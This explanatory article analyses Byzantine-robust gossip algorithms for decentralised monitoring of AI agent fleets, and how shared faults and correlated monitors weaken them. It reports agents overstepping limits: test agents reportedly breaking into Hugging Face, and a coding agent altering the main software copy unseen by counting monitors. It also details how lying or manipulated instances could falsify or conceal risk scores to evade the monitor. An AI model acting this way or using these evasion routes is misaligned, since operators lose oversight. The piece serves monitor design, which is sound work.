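*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) presents a rule for computers that train a machine-learning model together and exchange its parameters with their neighbours. Each node averages its neighbours' values with its own, but treats any value further than a clipping radius τ from its own as if it were exactly τ away. If τ is 0.05, a node at 0.01 treats reports of 0.5 and 500 both as 0.06.

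The rule brings honest nodes' values closer together as long as dishonest nodes control only a small share of the connections around each honest node. The share it can tolerate depends on how well the honest nodes are connected to one another. The number of connections dishonest nodes have matters more than the number of dishonest nodes, because a dishonest node can send a different message over each connection.

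He and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid such a condition. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, share a single link, and one liar has a link to each group. Every node in A holds 0 in both cases that follow. In the first case, every node in B holds 0, but the liar pretends to A that it belongs to another group, whose nodes all hold 1. In the second, every node in B holds 1, and the liar imitates a group of zeros. The nodes in A can't distinguish the two cases. The correct average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so their answer must be wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one case.

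Van Elst and colleagues prove that, even with clipping, nodes all converge to the ordinary average of the inputs, including the false ones, if they meet in pairs and keep the same clipping radius τ. When two nodes meet, their values move towards each other by the same clipped amount, so the total never changes. With τ = 0.05, a node that starts with a false score of 1 loses 0.025 in each exchange. After about 38 exchanges its score is close to the fleet's 0.01, and by then other nodes hold nearly all of the false score.

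This doesn't contradict He and colleagues, whose theorem describes a single step with a suitable radius, whereas in training the nodes also learn from their own data between steps. A suitable radius is hard to find. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) calls the radius a very sensitive parameter and says the original rule for setting it relies on information the nodes don't have. It proposes a rule the nodes can compute.

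### GoRank: estimating ranks by swapping scores

An instance's rank is one more than the number of instances with lower scores. A node can therefore estimate its rank by comparing its own score with a random sample of the others. If it can contact only a few neighbours, the scores have to travel to it. GoRank, which van Elst and colleagues published in 2025, does this as follows:

1. Each node keeps its own score and also carries a second score, which starts as a copy of its own.
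2. It compares the two and records 1 if its own score is higher, or 0 if not.
3. It estimates its rank as n times the average of its records so far, plus 1.
4. Two random neighbours swap the scores they are carrying, and the nodes repeat the comparison.

Swapping keeps exactly one travelling copy of each score. The copies move through the network at random, and after enough swaps each is equally likely to be at any node. A node's comparisons are then a fair sample of the whole fleet.

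The basic version assumes that no two scores are equal, so in the example fleet it would give all 9,900 ordinary instances rank 1. Van Elst, Colin and Clémençon (2025), in *Asynchronous Gossip Algorithms for Rank-Based Statistical Methods*, solve this by recording ½ for a tie and adding ½ instead of 1 at the end. Tied instances then share the average of their ranks, which is 4,950.5 for the ordinary instances and 9,950.5 for the 100 bad ones.

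The speed depends on a constant c, which is larger for better-connected networks. After t iterations, the average of a node's estimate over many runs differs from its true rank r by at most

n^1.5 · √(u(1 − u)) / (ct), where u = (r − 1)/n.

The typical error in a single run falls only in proportion to 1/√(ct), so halving it takes four times as many iterations. The follow-up paper proves the same rate for nodes without a common clock.

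The factor √(u(1 − u)) is 0.5 at the median but 0.1 at the 99th percentile, so the highest and lowest ranks are the easiest to estimate. Errors in a simulation with 500 nodes followed this curve. Van Elst and colleagues also found that the constant c was about 240 times larger when every node could contact every other than when the nodes formed a grid, and that GoRank was much slower on the grid. Even there, it approximated the ranks faster than a 2011 algorithm in which nodes swap ranks that are out of order.

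GoRank needs many exchanges in a large fleet. If all 10,000 nodes can contact one another, each swap gives a node roughly one new random comparison. An instance near the 99th percentile then needs about 9,900 comparisons to find its rank to within about ten places. The tournaments described earlier find the value at that percentile in 44 rounds. GoRank's advantage is that it works on any connected network, apart from a few special shapes.

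### GoTrim: averaging without the extremes

GoTrim uses these ranks to compute a trimmed mean by gossip. To leave out the m lowest and m highest scores, each node gives its own score a weight of n/(n − 2m) if its estimated rank is between m + 1 and n − m, and 0 otherwise. The nodes average the weighted scores in pairs, as in ordinary gossip.

The rank estimates keep changing, so each node has to keep correcting its contribution. If m is 100 in the fleet of 10,000, the weight is about 1.02. A node with a score of 0.5 that first estimates its rank at 9,000 adds 0.51 to its running value. If its estimate later passes 9,900, it subtracts that 0.51. The correction spreads the same way the mistake did. Most mistakes come from nodes whose ranks are close to the cut-off, because their estimates have to be the most precise.

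The average of a node's estimate over many runs approaches the trimmed mean at a rate of 1/(c²t). Van Elst and colleagues also calculate how many false inputs the estimate can tolerate after a given number of iterations. At first it may tolerate none, because a node with an extreme score may not yet have identified it as extreme. With more iterations, the tolerated share approaches that of an exact trimmed mean, which is m/n, or 1% in this example.

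In one experiment, van Elst and colleagues multiplied 10% of 500 values by ten and had GoTrim trim 20% from each end. In another, they used temperatures from about a hundred sensors in Basel, shifted some of the readings by 100 degrees, and let only sensors within a kilometre of each other communicate. In both experiments, GoTrim soon became more accurate than the ordinary average and then approached the true trimmed mean.

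These results cover only false inputs. They assume that every node, including one with a false score, compares, swaps and averages as the protocol requires. A node that breaks the protocol can do much more harm. Suppose one such node replaces each score it carries with 1 before swapping it. Each swap can permanently remove an honest score from circulation. By the time the other nodes have made 9,900 comparisons, about 63% of the travelling scores are false. An honest instance with the highest score in the fleet would then estimate its rank at about 6,300.

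### Using ranks to measure the tail

GoTrim removes the scores that a fleet monitor has to measure, but GoRank could find them. In a fleet of 10,000, an instance that estimates its rank at more than 9,900 is probably in the top 1% and can raise an alarm itself.

The follow-up paper's more flexible algorithm can add up any function of the scores, weighted by any function of their ranks. A weight of 1/100 for the hundred highest ranks and 0 for the rest would give the expected shortfall at 0.99, but the result would be as sensitive to false scores as before. Van Elst and colleagues do not try this weighting. They prove a rate of convergence only for trimmed means and the Wilcoxon statistic, which adds up the ranks of one group of instances. An operator could use the Wilcoxon statistic to test whether instances with a new model version tend to score higher than the others.

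### An adversary that chooses new nodes in every round

Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2025 and at a conference in 2026, allow nodes to deviate from the protocol. An adversary chooses up to βn nodes at the start of each round. It can then replace any message to or from these nodes with anything, and it may send different false messages to different peers.

The adversary can pick different nodes in the next round. It has unlimited computing power and knows everything that has happened so far, but it doesn't know which peers the nodes will contact in the current round. A fixed group of βn liars and messages corrupted by faulty software are both special cases.

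All the algorithms use pulls, because a liar can't choose who contacts it. If ten of 10,000 nodes lie and every other node makes one request, about ten of the answers are false. Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that with pushes, a liar could send false values to any number of nodes unless something restricted it. Lies can still spread through pulls, because an honest node that adopts a false score will pass it on when others ask. The analysis therefore has to track both new lies and those that honest nodes have already adopted.

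The model also assumes that rounds are synchronised and that any node can contact any other. The cases without a common clock and with missing links remain open problems.

### Finding the median despite liars

To find the median, each node repeatedly adopts the middle of three scores, as in the original tournaments. If a share p of nodes hold a score below the target range, lies can raise the share of bad answers to p + β, so the expected share after one step is at most

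3(p + β)² − 2(p + β)³.

When p is near one half, a step without liars multiplies its distance from one half by about 1.5. Liars can first reduce that distance by β. If p starts ε below one half, the step then leaves it about 1.5(ε − β) below, which is farther than before only if ε is greater than 3β. The proof requires ε to be at least 14β.

Further steps can't eliminate every error, because each step brings new false answers. If 1% of nodes give false answers, about three nodes in 10,000 receive two or more false answers out of three in any step. Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues therefore add a sampling phase, in which each node pulls a larger number of scores, K, and takes their median without passing anything on. With K = 5, a node gets a wrong result only if at least three of its five answers are false, which happens to about one node in 100,000.

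Using samples from the start would be slower but safer, because a lie in the sampling phase affects only the node that receives it. A tournament is fast because the number of original scores that can influence a node's answer triples with every step, but the number of opportunities to insert a lie grows equally quickly.

The operator chooses the share γ of nodes that may end with a wrong answer. The required K grows in proportion to log(1/γ)/log(1/β). A node can't detect that its own answer is wrong, so an operator who reads the result from a single node has a risk of about γ of getting a wrong answer, plus the risk that the node reports falsely.

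### Other percentiles and averages

For a high percentile, the nodes first move the target to the median with the original two-score tournaments. The stopping rule is new. Nodes can't observe how many others hold a high score, so they calculate the share in advance from φ, ε and an assumed limit on β. If a share h of nodes hold a score below the target range, the expected share after the next step is between (h − β)² and (h + β)². The nodes track the lower value and stop when it is just under one half.

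To estimate the average of scores between 0 and M, each node repeatedly pulls two values and adopts their average. It replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. Unlike in push-sum, the total can change, but false reports can shift the expected average by at most 2βM per step. A final sampling phase removes most of the remaining wrong answers.

The table gives the conditions under which the proofs hold.

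| Task | Largest β allowed | Smallest ε allowed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Median | ε/14 | n^(−0.0019) |
| Moving another percentile to the median | ε^2.5/16, with ε at most 1/6 | (log n / n)^(1/5) |
| Average, with an error of εM | (ε/100)^2.5 | (log n)^(6/5) / n^(1/5) |

### How many rounds the algorithms need

The median and the other percentiles take

O(log 1/ε + log log 1/γ + log(1/γ)/log(1/β))

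rounds. If the operator fixes ε and γ, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. A monitor that accepts wrong answers at 1% of its nodes could therefore use the same number of rounds for 10,000 instances as for 10 million.

The last term is unavoidable because some nodes are unlucky. A node contacts a liar in any round with probability β, so after t rounds a share β^t of the nodes have heard from nobody else. They have no reliable information, whatever the algorithm does with the messages. Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that with fewer than

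log(1/(2γ)) / log(1/β)

rounds, more than a share γ of the nodes are in this position with probability at least one tenth. In a fleet of 10,000 where no node may end with a wrong answer, this means at least two rounds if 1% lie and four if 10% lie.

The other terms come from the argument about two networks whose values differ by a small shift, adapted to allow a share γ of wrong answers. The percentile algorithms therefore need at most a constant factor more rounds than the best possible ones, and the averaging algorithm comes close to this.

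### Applying the theorem to a 99th percentile

The condition on β is very strict for a tail measure. If one instance in 10,000 sends false reports, β is 0.0001, and ε must be at least about 0.076 for ε^2.5/16 to reach that value. The guarantee then allows any rank from about 9,140 to the maximum, which includes the whole 1% tail and about 760 ranks below it.

| Rank error ε | Ranks permitted for the 99th percentile of 10,000 | Largest share of liars |
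|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | about 9,140 to 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 9,850 to 9,950 | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.001 | 9,890 to 9,910 | 1 in 500 million |

A fleet of 10,000 is also too small for the theorem. If the constant factor is 1, the smallest ε the theorem allows for moving a percentile in that fleet is about 0.25, which is above its limit of 1/6. An ε of 0.005 would require about ten trillion nodes. The median algorithm that follows would require a number of nodes more than 1,200 digits long.

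Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise these conditions and that their analysis is probably not tight. They consider a small constant ε enough for many applications. That is reasonable for a median but not for a tail, where ε has to be a small fraction of 1%. For the median alone, they cite a tighter 2011 result by Doerr and colleagues, which tolerates up to √n liars (100 in this fleet) with a rank error of about 0.03 if the constant in the error bound is 1.

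The proofs use conservative bounds in several places. For the median tournament, the proof relies on each step multiplying p's distance from one half by only 157/156, although the actual factor without liars is about 1.5. For ε = 0.05 and very few liars, the proof therefore allows for almost 300 steps when about five would be enough. Random errors can triple in each of these steps, which is why the exponent is only 0.0019.

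The power 2.5 in the condition for other percentiles arises in a similar way. The effect of an early lie roughly doubles with each later step, and the proof allows for up to 1.5 log₂(1/ε) steps, so the effect may grow by a factor of up to ε^−1.5. To keep the final effect below about ε, β must be smaller than about ε^2.5. With ε = 0.005, the proof allows for growth by a factor of about 2,800, but the 99th percentile takes only about six steps, which gives a factor of 64.

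The proof also leaves out the growth of the target range and relies only on the range not shrinking. With ε = 0.005 and no liars, the range contains 1% of the scores at the start, and nearly 30% of the nodes hold one of those scores at the end. The published stopping rule can't benefit from this growth either, because it places the bottom edge of the range next to the median. An operator who placed the centre there, as in the earlier calculation with 44 rounds, would leave room for errors on both sides.

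### A direct calculation for ten liars

The effect of liars on the 99th percentile can be estimated from the expected shares. This estimate is not a proof, because it uses averages and ignores random variation between runs.

Let ℓ be the share of nodes that hold neither a top-1% score nor an invented one. It starts at 0.99. If the liars answer every request with an invented high score, a node remains in this group only if both of its answers come from honest nodes that are in the group too. The share after one step is therefore ((1 − β)ℓ)², and after t steps it is

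(1 − β)^(2^(t+1) − 2) · 0.99^(2^t).

The first factor is the liars' effect, and the second is what the share would be without liars. With β = 0.001 and six steps, the first factor is 0.999^126, or 0.88. Liars then raise the share of nodes with a true or invented tail score from 47% to 54%.

This has nearly the same effect as shifting the target by 2β, or 20 ranks. Lies in the first step shift it by β, just as false inputs would. By the second step the share of high scores has roughly doubled, so the same number of lies adds only β/2. The third step adds β/4, and the sum β + β/2 + β/4 + … approaches 2β. No method can prevent the shift of β from false inputs, and continued lying during the tournament adds about another β. Lies in the later search for the median add less than a tenth of β, because scores near the target are widespread by then.

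Concealment works differently, as the table for ten liars in a fleet of 10,000 shows.

| What the liars do | Nodes with a true or invented tail score after six steps | Approximate shift in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as all nodes are honest | 47.4% | none |
| Ten ordinary instances start with a false high score, then obey | 50.7% | 10 ranks too high |
| Ten ordinary instances give a false high answer to every request | 53.7% | 20 ranks too high |
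| Ten tail instances answer 0 to every request | 43.8% | 10 ranks too low |
| An adversary picks ten nodes with tail scores in each round and makes them answer 0 | 40.2% | 20 ranks too low |

Ten fixed instances that hide their own scores gain almost nothing by also lying during the tournament. They receive only 0.1% of the requests, and other nodes spread the remaining tail scores without them. The adversary in the last row is more effective because, unlike a fixed group of compromised instances, it can find out in each round which nodes hold tail scores.

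For the alarm at 0.2, this shift adds to the tournaments' random error. With no liars, the alarm is uncertain when about 80 to 120 instances are above the threshold. Ten liars widen that range to about 60 to 140, which is much better than the theorem's guarantee but still too wide for an operator who needs to distinguish 90 bad instances from 110.

By this calculation, the breakdown point is also lower than with a central collector. With 50 liars, 47% of the nodes hold an invented score after six steps, about the same share as would hold a true top-1% score if nobody lied. About 50 liars could therefore make the fleet return a value of their choice, whereas it would take 101 with an honest collector.

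Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues report no simulations. Before relying on these figures, an operator would have to run simulations in which the lying agents try several strategies.

### Counting with liars

An operator with a fixed threshold might prefer to count the instances above it. The robust averaging algorithm could replace push-sum for this count, with the same starting values of 1 and 0. Its proven guarantee is not useful here, because with one liar in 10,000 it permits an error larger than 1.

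The expected values are more encouraging, at least with a single liar. The squared differences between nodes halve at each step, so 14 steps bring the typical difference below 0.001. A liar that always answers 1 raises the average by about 0.0001 per step. Over 14 steps it adds about 14 instances to the count, compared with the 500 that one liar added to push-sum in the earlier example.

Ten liars would raise the count from 100 to about 240, but they shift the result of the tournaments by only about 20 ranks. Later lies have less and less effect in the tournaments, whereas in averaging a lie in the last step has almost as much effect as one in the first. An operator who expects liars would therefore do better to find the 99th percentile by tournament and compare it with the threshold than to count the instances above the threshold directly.

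## Do the assumptions hold for AI agents? Evidence from 2025 and 2026

If ten of 10,000 instances report falsely, the tournaments' estimate of the 99th percentile shifts by about 20 ranks, and about 50 such instances can determine the result. The algorithms are therefore useful only if the adversarial fraction β stays well below 1%. A fraction that low is plausible when instances fail for unrelated reasons. But copies of an AI agent share a model, and usually prompts, tools and monitoring software too, so a single fault can make thousands of them report falsely in the same hour.

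### Independent faults and shared faults

Suppose each of the 10,000 instances has a 0.1% chance of reporting falsely in any given hour, independently of the others. On average, ten report falsely each hour. The number exceeds 20 in fewer than two hours out of a thousand, and it practically never reaches 50.

Now suppose the instances have no faults of their own, but every hour there is a 0.1% chance that something they share fails and makes 60% of them report falsely. The average number reporting falsely is only six, because there are none in 999 hours out of a thousand. But about once every six weeks, 6,000 instances report falsely in the same hour.

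| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of liars per hour | 10 | 6 |
| Liars in an ordinary hour | about 10 | 0 |
| Liars in the worst hour of a thousand | about 21 | 6,000 |
| Share of liars in that hour | 0.21% | 60% |
| The same share in a fleet of a million | 0.11% | 60% |

A larger fleet makes independent faults more predictable but doesn't help with the shared one. Testing instances one at a time would make the second fleet look slightly better even though it is more dangerous, because an instance picked at random reports falsely 0.06% of the time in that fleet and 0.1% of the time in the first.

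If 6,000 instances misbehave during the bad hour but report 0.01, as the 4,000 healthy ones truthfully do, the reports are identical to those of a healthy fleet. No aggregation rule can then detect the misbehavior from the reports, whether they are spread by gossip or sent to a central collector.

A much smaller shared fault is enough to control the 99th percentile. A fault in a tool that only 2% of the instances use can make 200 instances report false values, about twice as many as needed even when the collector is honest.

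### Faulty behaviour and faulty reports

Monitoring can detect some shared faults. If a bad model update makes 6,000 instances misbehave but their checks still work, all 6,000 report high scores. The average, the median and the 99th percentile all rise, and even a crude monitor will detect the fault. The algorithms fail only if the fault also affects the reports. That could happen if the same model does the work and judges the transcript, or if every check reads the same log and an attacker alters it.

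In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) took part, which gives an idea of how many agents can misbehave together.

That figure describes correlated conduct. It doesn't show that any agent falsified a monitoring report, and if the reports on those agents had been honest, the exceedance fraction would have been far above any sensible alarm level. The agents were also in contact with one another, so the figure can't separate the effects of a shared model from those of agents influencing each other. But it makes it hard to assume that misconduct in a fleet will always stay below 1%.

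### Risk that a larger fleet does not dilute

Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem about shared faults. In their model, the harm an agent causes is the sum of an independent part, with mean μ, and a common part. With probability p, a shared event occurs and the common part adds an average harm of M per agent. Otherwise, the common part is zero. As the fleet grows, the average of the independent parts approaches μ, but the common part remains.

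They measure the risk by expected shortfall over time, which is the fleet's average harm in the worst share 1 − τ of periods. If p is at most 1 − τ, this tends to

μ + Mp / (1 − τ)

however large the fleet becomes. In their example, μ is 0.15, M is 1, p is 0.03 and τ is 0.95. The mean harm is 0.18, but in the worst 5% of periods it is 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

The same formula applies to false reports. In the shared-fault example, M is 6,000 liars, p is 0.001 and μ is 0, so the worst 1% of hours have an average of 600 liars, compared with about 19 when faults are independent.

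The theorem and the simulation both assume that the common event is the only link between agents, so the simulation checks the algebra but is not evidence about real fleets. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative and describe fitting them to real deployments as the central open problem. An operator can learn from this work that shared faults set a minimum level of risk, but not how large that minimum is.

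### How one fault can reach many instances

The adversarial fraction can also grow from a single compromised instance. Nagaraj and Lee model this with a standard result about epidemics on random networks. Let R be the average number of other agents to which a compromised agent passes the fault. If R is below 1, the outbreak stops after a few agents. If R is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of the fleet, where

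S = 1 − e^(−RS).

For R = 2, S is 80%. Dividing the fleet into isolated groups confines an outbreak that starts in one place to a single group. With four groups, it reaches at most 20% of the fleet, and with 16 groups, 5%. In a fleet of 10,000, 5% is 500 compromised instances, five times the size of a 1% tail. Limiting the outbreak to 100 instances would take about 80 groups.

Agents can also pass on a fault by persuasion. A compromised agent makes a request with a plausible reason, and another agent carries it out using its own legitimate permissions. Suppose each compromised agent passes the fault to an average of 0.8 others through a technical weakness and 0.4 through persuasion. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they give R = 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Dividing the network doesn't prevent this if agents in different groups can still send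 each other text.

Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent that has been persuaded to take a harmful action can then spread the fault by both routes. If it can only persuade others, one of the numbers must exceed 1 by itself. Nagaraj and Lee think the assumption usually holds when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. They have no measurements of either number.

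### Monitors that share an error

Even when nobody lies, scores may be wrong in the same way. Nagaraj and Lee consider N monitors that take noisy readings of the same quantity. Each reading has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. The variance of the average reading is then

σ² · (r + (1 − r)/N).

Only the second term vanishes as N grows. The table shows how many fully independent monitors would be equally accurate.

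| Number of monitors | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 monitors therefore provide only as much information as ten independent ones. This weakens the earlier case for a fleet average, which fluctuates a hundred times less than a single score only if the errors are independent. If one model scores all the instances and its errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average fluctuates about three times less.

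A shared error of this kind slows detection but does not prevent it. But some violations do not change the data that the monitors read. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations, but none records what the operations affect. The agent then performs the same number of operations on the main version of the software instead of on a scratch copy. Adding more monitors that only count operations would not help detect this change, but a single monitor that reads the target would detect it.

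Taking readings at different times doesn't correct a persistent error either. Staggering the monitors shortens the gaps between readings, but a monitor that misreads a certain action will misread it at any time.

These results come from a simplified model in which two or three numbers describe an agent's risk, random noise disturbs them, and a violation pushes them steadily in one direction. The formulas also assume that all the readings go to one place. Nagaraj and Lee treat a decentralised system as an approximation to this, which improves as the network becomes better connected. They cite earlier work for that claim and do not prove a new result.

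### What a median costs

Monitors can protect their combined reading against liars by taking the median instead of the mean, but the median uses honest reports less efficiently. For a large number of independent readings with normally distributed errors, the median's variance is π/2 (about 1.57) times the mean's, so it keeps only 2/π (about 64%) of the information.

Nagaraj and Lee convert this into time. If monitors take a reading every Δ seconds, the expected delay before they detect a violation is

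Δ/2 + Δ · ln(1/α) / D,

where α is the tolerated level of false alarms and D measures how well one round of readings distinguishes a violation from normal behaviour. The median reduces D to 2/π of its value, so the second term, which is nearly the whole delay, becomes π/2 times as long.

In the example of a coding agent, Δ is one second, α is 0.01 and D is 0.1. The mean detects the violation after about 47 seconds and the median after about 73. The agent takes 100 seconds to drift out of its permitted range, so the median is still fast enough, but it leaves only about 27 seconds to spare, compared with about 53 for the mean.

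In a large fleet with a shared error, using the median instead of the mean raises the variance by much less than a factor of π/2. The shared error shifts every reading by the same amount, so it shifts the mean and the median equally. Only the variance from independent errors grows by a factor of π/2, and with 10,000 monitors and r = 0.1, that variance is so small that the total rises by less than 0.1%. Most of the variance comes from the shared error, which the median does not reduce. The factor of π/2 applies only to estimates of a typical value, not to a 99th percentile.

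Detection always comes too late to stop a harmful action that is instantaneous and irreversible, such as sending a payment. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if monitoring has no influence on how often such actions occur, it can't reduce the probability of one. This follows almost directly from the assumption, but it matters in practice because an operator can often change the assumed conditions, by removing permission to send payments or by making payments wait for confirmation.

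### Agreement among similar models

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research group Gradient Institute, warns that agreement among AI agents with a common origin doesn't justify the extra trust people tend to place in a finding that several reviewers reach independently. If every agent has the same blind spot, they will all confidently give the same wrong answer, and it will look to the operator as if the system has checked its own work.

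Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of violations. If the checks are independent, all three miss the same violation only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each check's misses come from a blind spot in the model that runs all three, they will all miss at least 5% of violations, and adding more copies of the model would not lower that minimum.

Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models as evidence that such blind spots are common. When two models both answered a benchmark question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On four-option questions, models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted between models from different companies.

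The 60% figure applies only to benchmark questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, how often they make errors in risk scores, or how much of a fleet would fail at once. Still, it is a reason to doubt any calculation that multiplies the error rates of several AI monitors as if their errors were independent. Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement in a new or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign.

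### Language models that have to reach agreement

Shared faults could push the number of liars above the limit the algorithms assume. The algorithms also require honest nodes to follow the protocol exactly, and three recent papers examine how language models behave when they have to reach agreement themselves.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* began with 600 games that had no liars. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had 50 rounds to agree on a whole number that one of them had started with. They succeeded in 41.6% of the games. Agents running Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of their games, and those running the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present, even though none were, reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

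The experimenters then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents running the larger model. Agreement became even rarer, mostly because games ran out of time and seldom because the agents settled on a bad value. The voting rule contributed to the timeouts, since a game ended early only if two thirds of all the agents voted to stop. With four liars among 12 agents, every honest agent had to vote in favour.

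Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a classical filter helps. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and told the liars to pull the others towards opposite ends of a range from 0 to 50. The one-third limit allows up to seven liars alongside 15 honest agents, but with only two liars, the honest agents' success rate ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the settings. Each rate comes from only ten games, so part of the variation is chance.

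The filter is a program that removes the few lowest and highest numbers before an agent sees them. In one test, it removed six from each end, although no game had more than four liars. The honest agents then agreed in every game. Even without liars, the filter raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. This is likely because it left each agent with only two or three of the 15 numbers, all from the middle, so the agents had little to disagree about.

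Anand and Pappas point out that their liars didn't know about the filter and chose extreme numbers, which it is certain to remove. A liar that stayed within the range of the honest agents' numbers might get past it. Agreement on any number also counts as success in the game, whereas a fleet monitor needs the right one. On a network with fewer links, the agents usually agreed without the filter when there were up to four liars, and the filter added little.

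Lee and colleagues gave agents problems with checkable answers. In their method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to a fixed number of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer. They compared this with an earlier method in which agents report their confidence and others trust the most confident. The liars always claimed complete confidence.

The table shows the main results. Lee and colleagues measure success as the share of problems on which a majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer.

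| Study | Honest agents | Liars | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Agents Agree?* | 4, 8 or 16, Qwen3-8B or 14B | 0 | 41.6% | not tested |
| Anand and Pappas | 15, Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 30% | 100% |
| Anand and Pappas | 15, Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 20% | 100% |
| Lee and colleagues, AIME 2025 mathematics problems | 6, two versions of Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0%, trusting stated confidence | 77–83% |
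| Lee and colleagues, HMMT-25 mathematics problems | 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10%, trusting stated confidence | 93.3% |

In the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model from OpenAI, solved every problem before the agents communicated. Trusting the liars' confidence made nearly all of those answers wrong. Filtering kept most of them correct, even though three liars among seven agents exceeds the one-third limit.

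This success is hard to transfer to risk scores. An agent can check a mathematical answer by working through the problem, but it can't check a peer's claim to have scored 0.01 without seeing what the peer did. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested networks of only seven or nine agents and a single type of lying.

The low success rates of the smaller models are weak evidence of what current models could do. They are also weak evidence about gossip algorithms, because a node in a tournament only has to pick the middle of three numbers, and a few lines of ordinary code do that correctly every time. The experiments are a good reason to use code for that step instead of a language model.

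### Whether a more diverse fleet would help

A fleet could use different models and different monitors so that one fault can't affect them all. Nagaraj and Lee agree that variety makes it harder for a technical attack to spread, since an exploit written for one system often fails on another.

How many different models a fleet needs depends on what the operator wants to measure. Suppose the 10,000 instances are split equally among five models, and each model has its own 0.1% chance per hour of a fault that makes 60% of its instances lie. A fault now produces 1,200 liars instead of 6,000. A median and Byzantine agreement can both tolerate that many, but it is still 12 times the 100 instances in a 1% tail. Faults also occur five times as often, because any of the five models can fail. Faults that can distort the 99th percentile have therefore become more frequent. Reducing the number of liars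 per fault to 100 would take 60 models.

This calculation assumes that the models fail independently. The study that Gradient Institute cites suggests that they don't, even when different companies build them. Gradient Institute still recommends variety, but says that it takes deliberate choices about models, training, prompts and reasoning methods, and that it may make individual agents less consistent or efficient.

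Agents that respond to each other may also become correlated without sharing a model. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in calm periods to 0.8 under stress, average harm quadruples, even if every agent runs a different model. Separating the agents into groups reduces the effect only if the groups don't all come under stress together.

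Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture, because nobody has tested it. They cite fairly reassuring evidence on herding in general. In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models playing a trading game followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for human participants. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some of the cases where doing so was profitable. An operator may therefore change λ unintentionally by rewriting a prompt.

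None of the three consensus studies compares a uniform fleet with a diverse one under a shared fault, so they don't settle whether variety helps. The case for variety is stronger for monitors than for agents. Lowering the correlation between monitors' errors from 0.1 to 0.01 makes 10,000 monitors equivalent to 99 independent ones instead of ten. Using a different model to read the same log may not lower the correlation this much, because a forged log would mislead both models. Using a monitor that gets its data from a separate source outside the agent's control is more likely to work.

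## Designing a decentralised fleet monitor

A gossip protocol can only combine the scores it receives, so the design starts with the software that computes them. The operator then has to decide which instances may report, which peers they contact, what each report contains and what happens after an alarm.

### What computes the score

Having each agent review its own transcript and report a score uses the fewest resources, but whatever corrupts the agent's behaviour can then corrupt its score too. For example, if hidden instructions on a web page can make an agent delete files, they can also make it report a score of 0.

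A separate program on the same host is harder to fool. It reads each action on its way to a tool, calculates the flagged share f(i)/a(i) and signs the result. The method works only as long as the agent can't change the program, its records or its signing key, so it fails if the agent gains control of the host.

A gateway on another machine removes that weakness. The agent can reach its tools only through the gateway, so the gateway receives every action and its target. But a gateway that serves many instances can falsify many scores at once. By the earlier estimate, about 50 liars can determine the result of a tournament in a fleet of 10,000, so each gateway should serve far fewer than 50 instances. Limiting the damage from one faulty gateway to ten instances would take 1,000 gateways.

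Hardware attestation lets others check which scoring program a host is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. The check works as follows:

1. When the scoring program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
2. The program creates a key for signing reports, which never leaves the protected area.
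3. The processor signs the hash and the public half of that key, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A peer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. It then knows that any report signed with the key came from the approved code.

*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if clients run their software in a trusted execution environment, it may be reasonable to assume that none of them is malicious. For a fleet of agents, that assumption would cover the scoring program but not the records it reads. If an agent works through a tool that doesn't appear in those records, the program will report a score of 0 with a valid attestation. A bug in the approved program is worse, because all 10,000 instances will pass attestation and report the same error.

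| What computes the score | What has to hold | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent is honest and has not been manipulated | One fault can corrupt both behaviour and score |
| A program on the agent's host | The agent can't take over the host | The agent may break out, or the administrator may alter the program |
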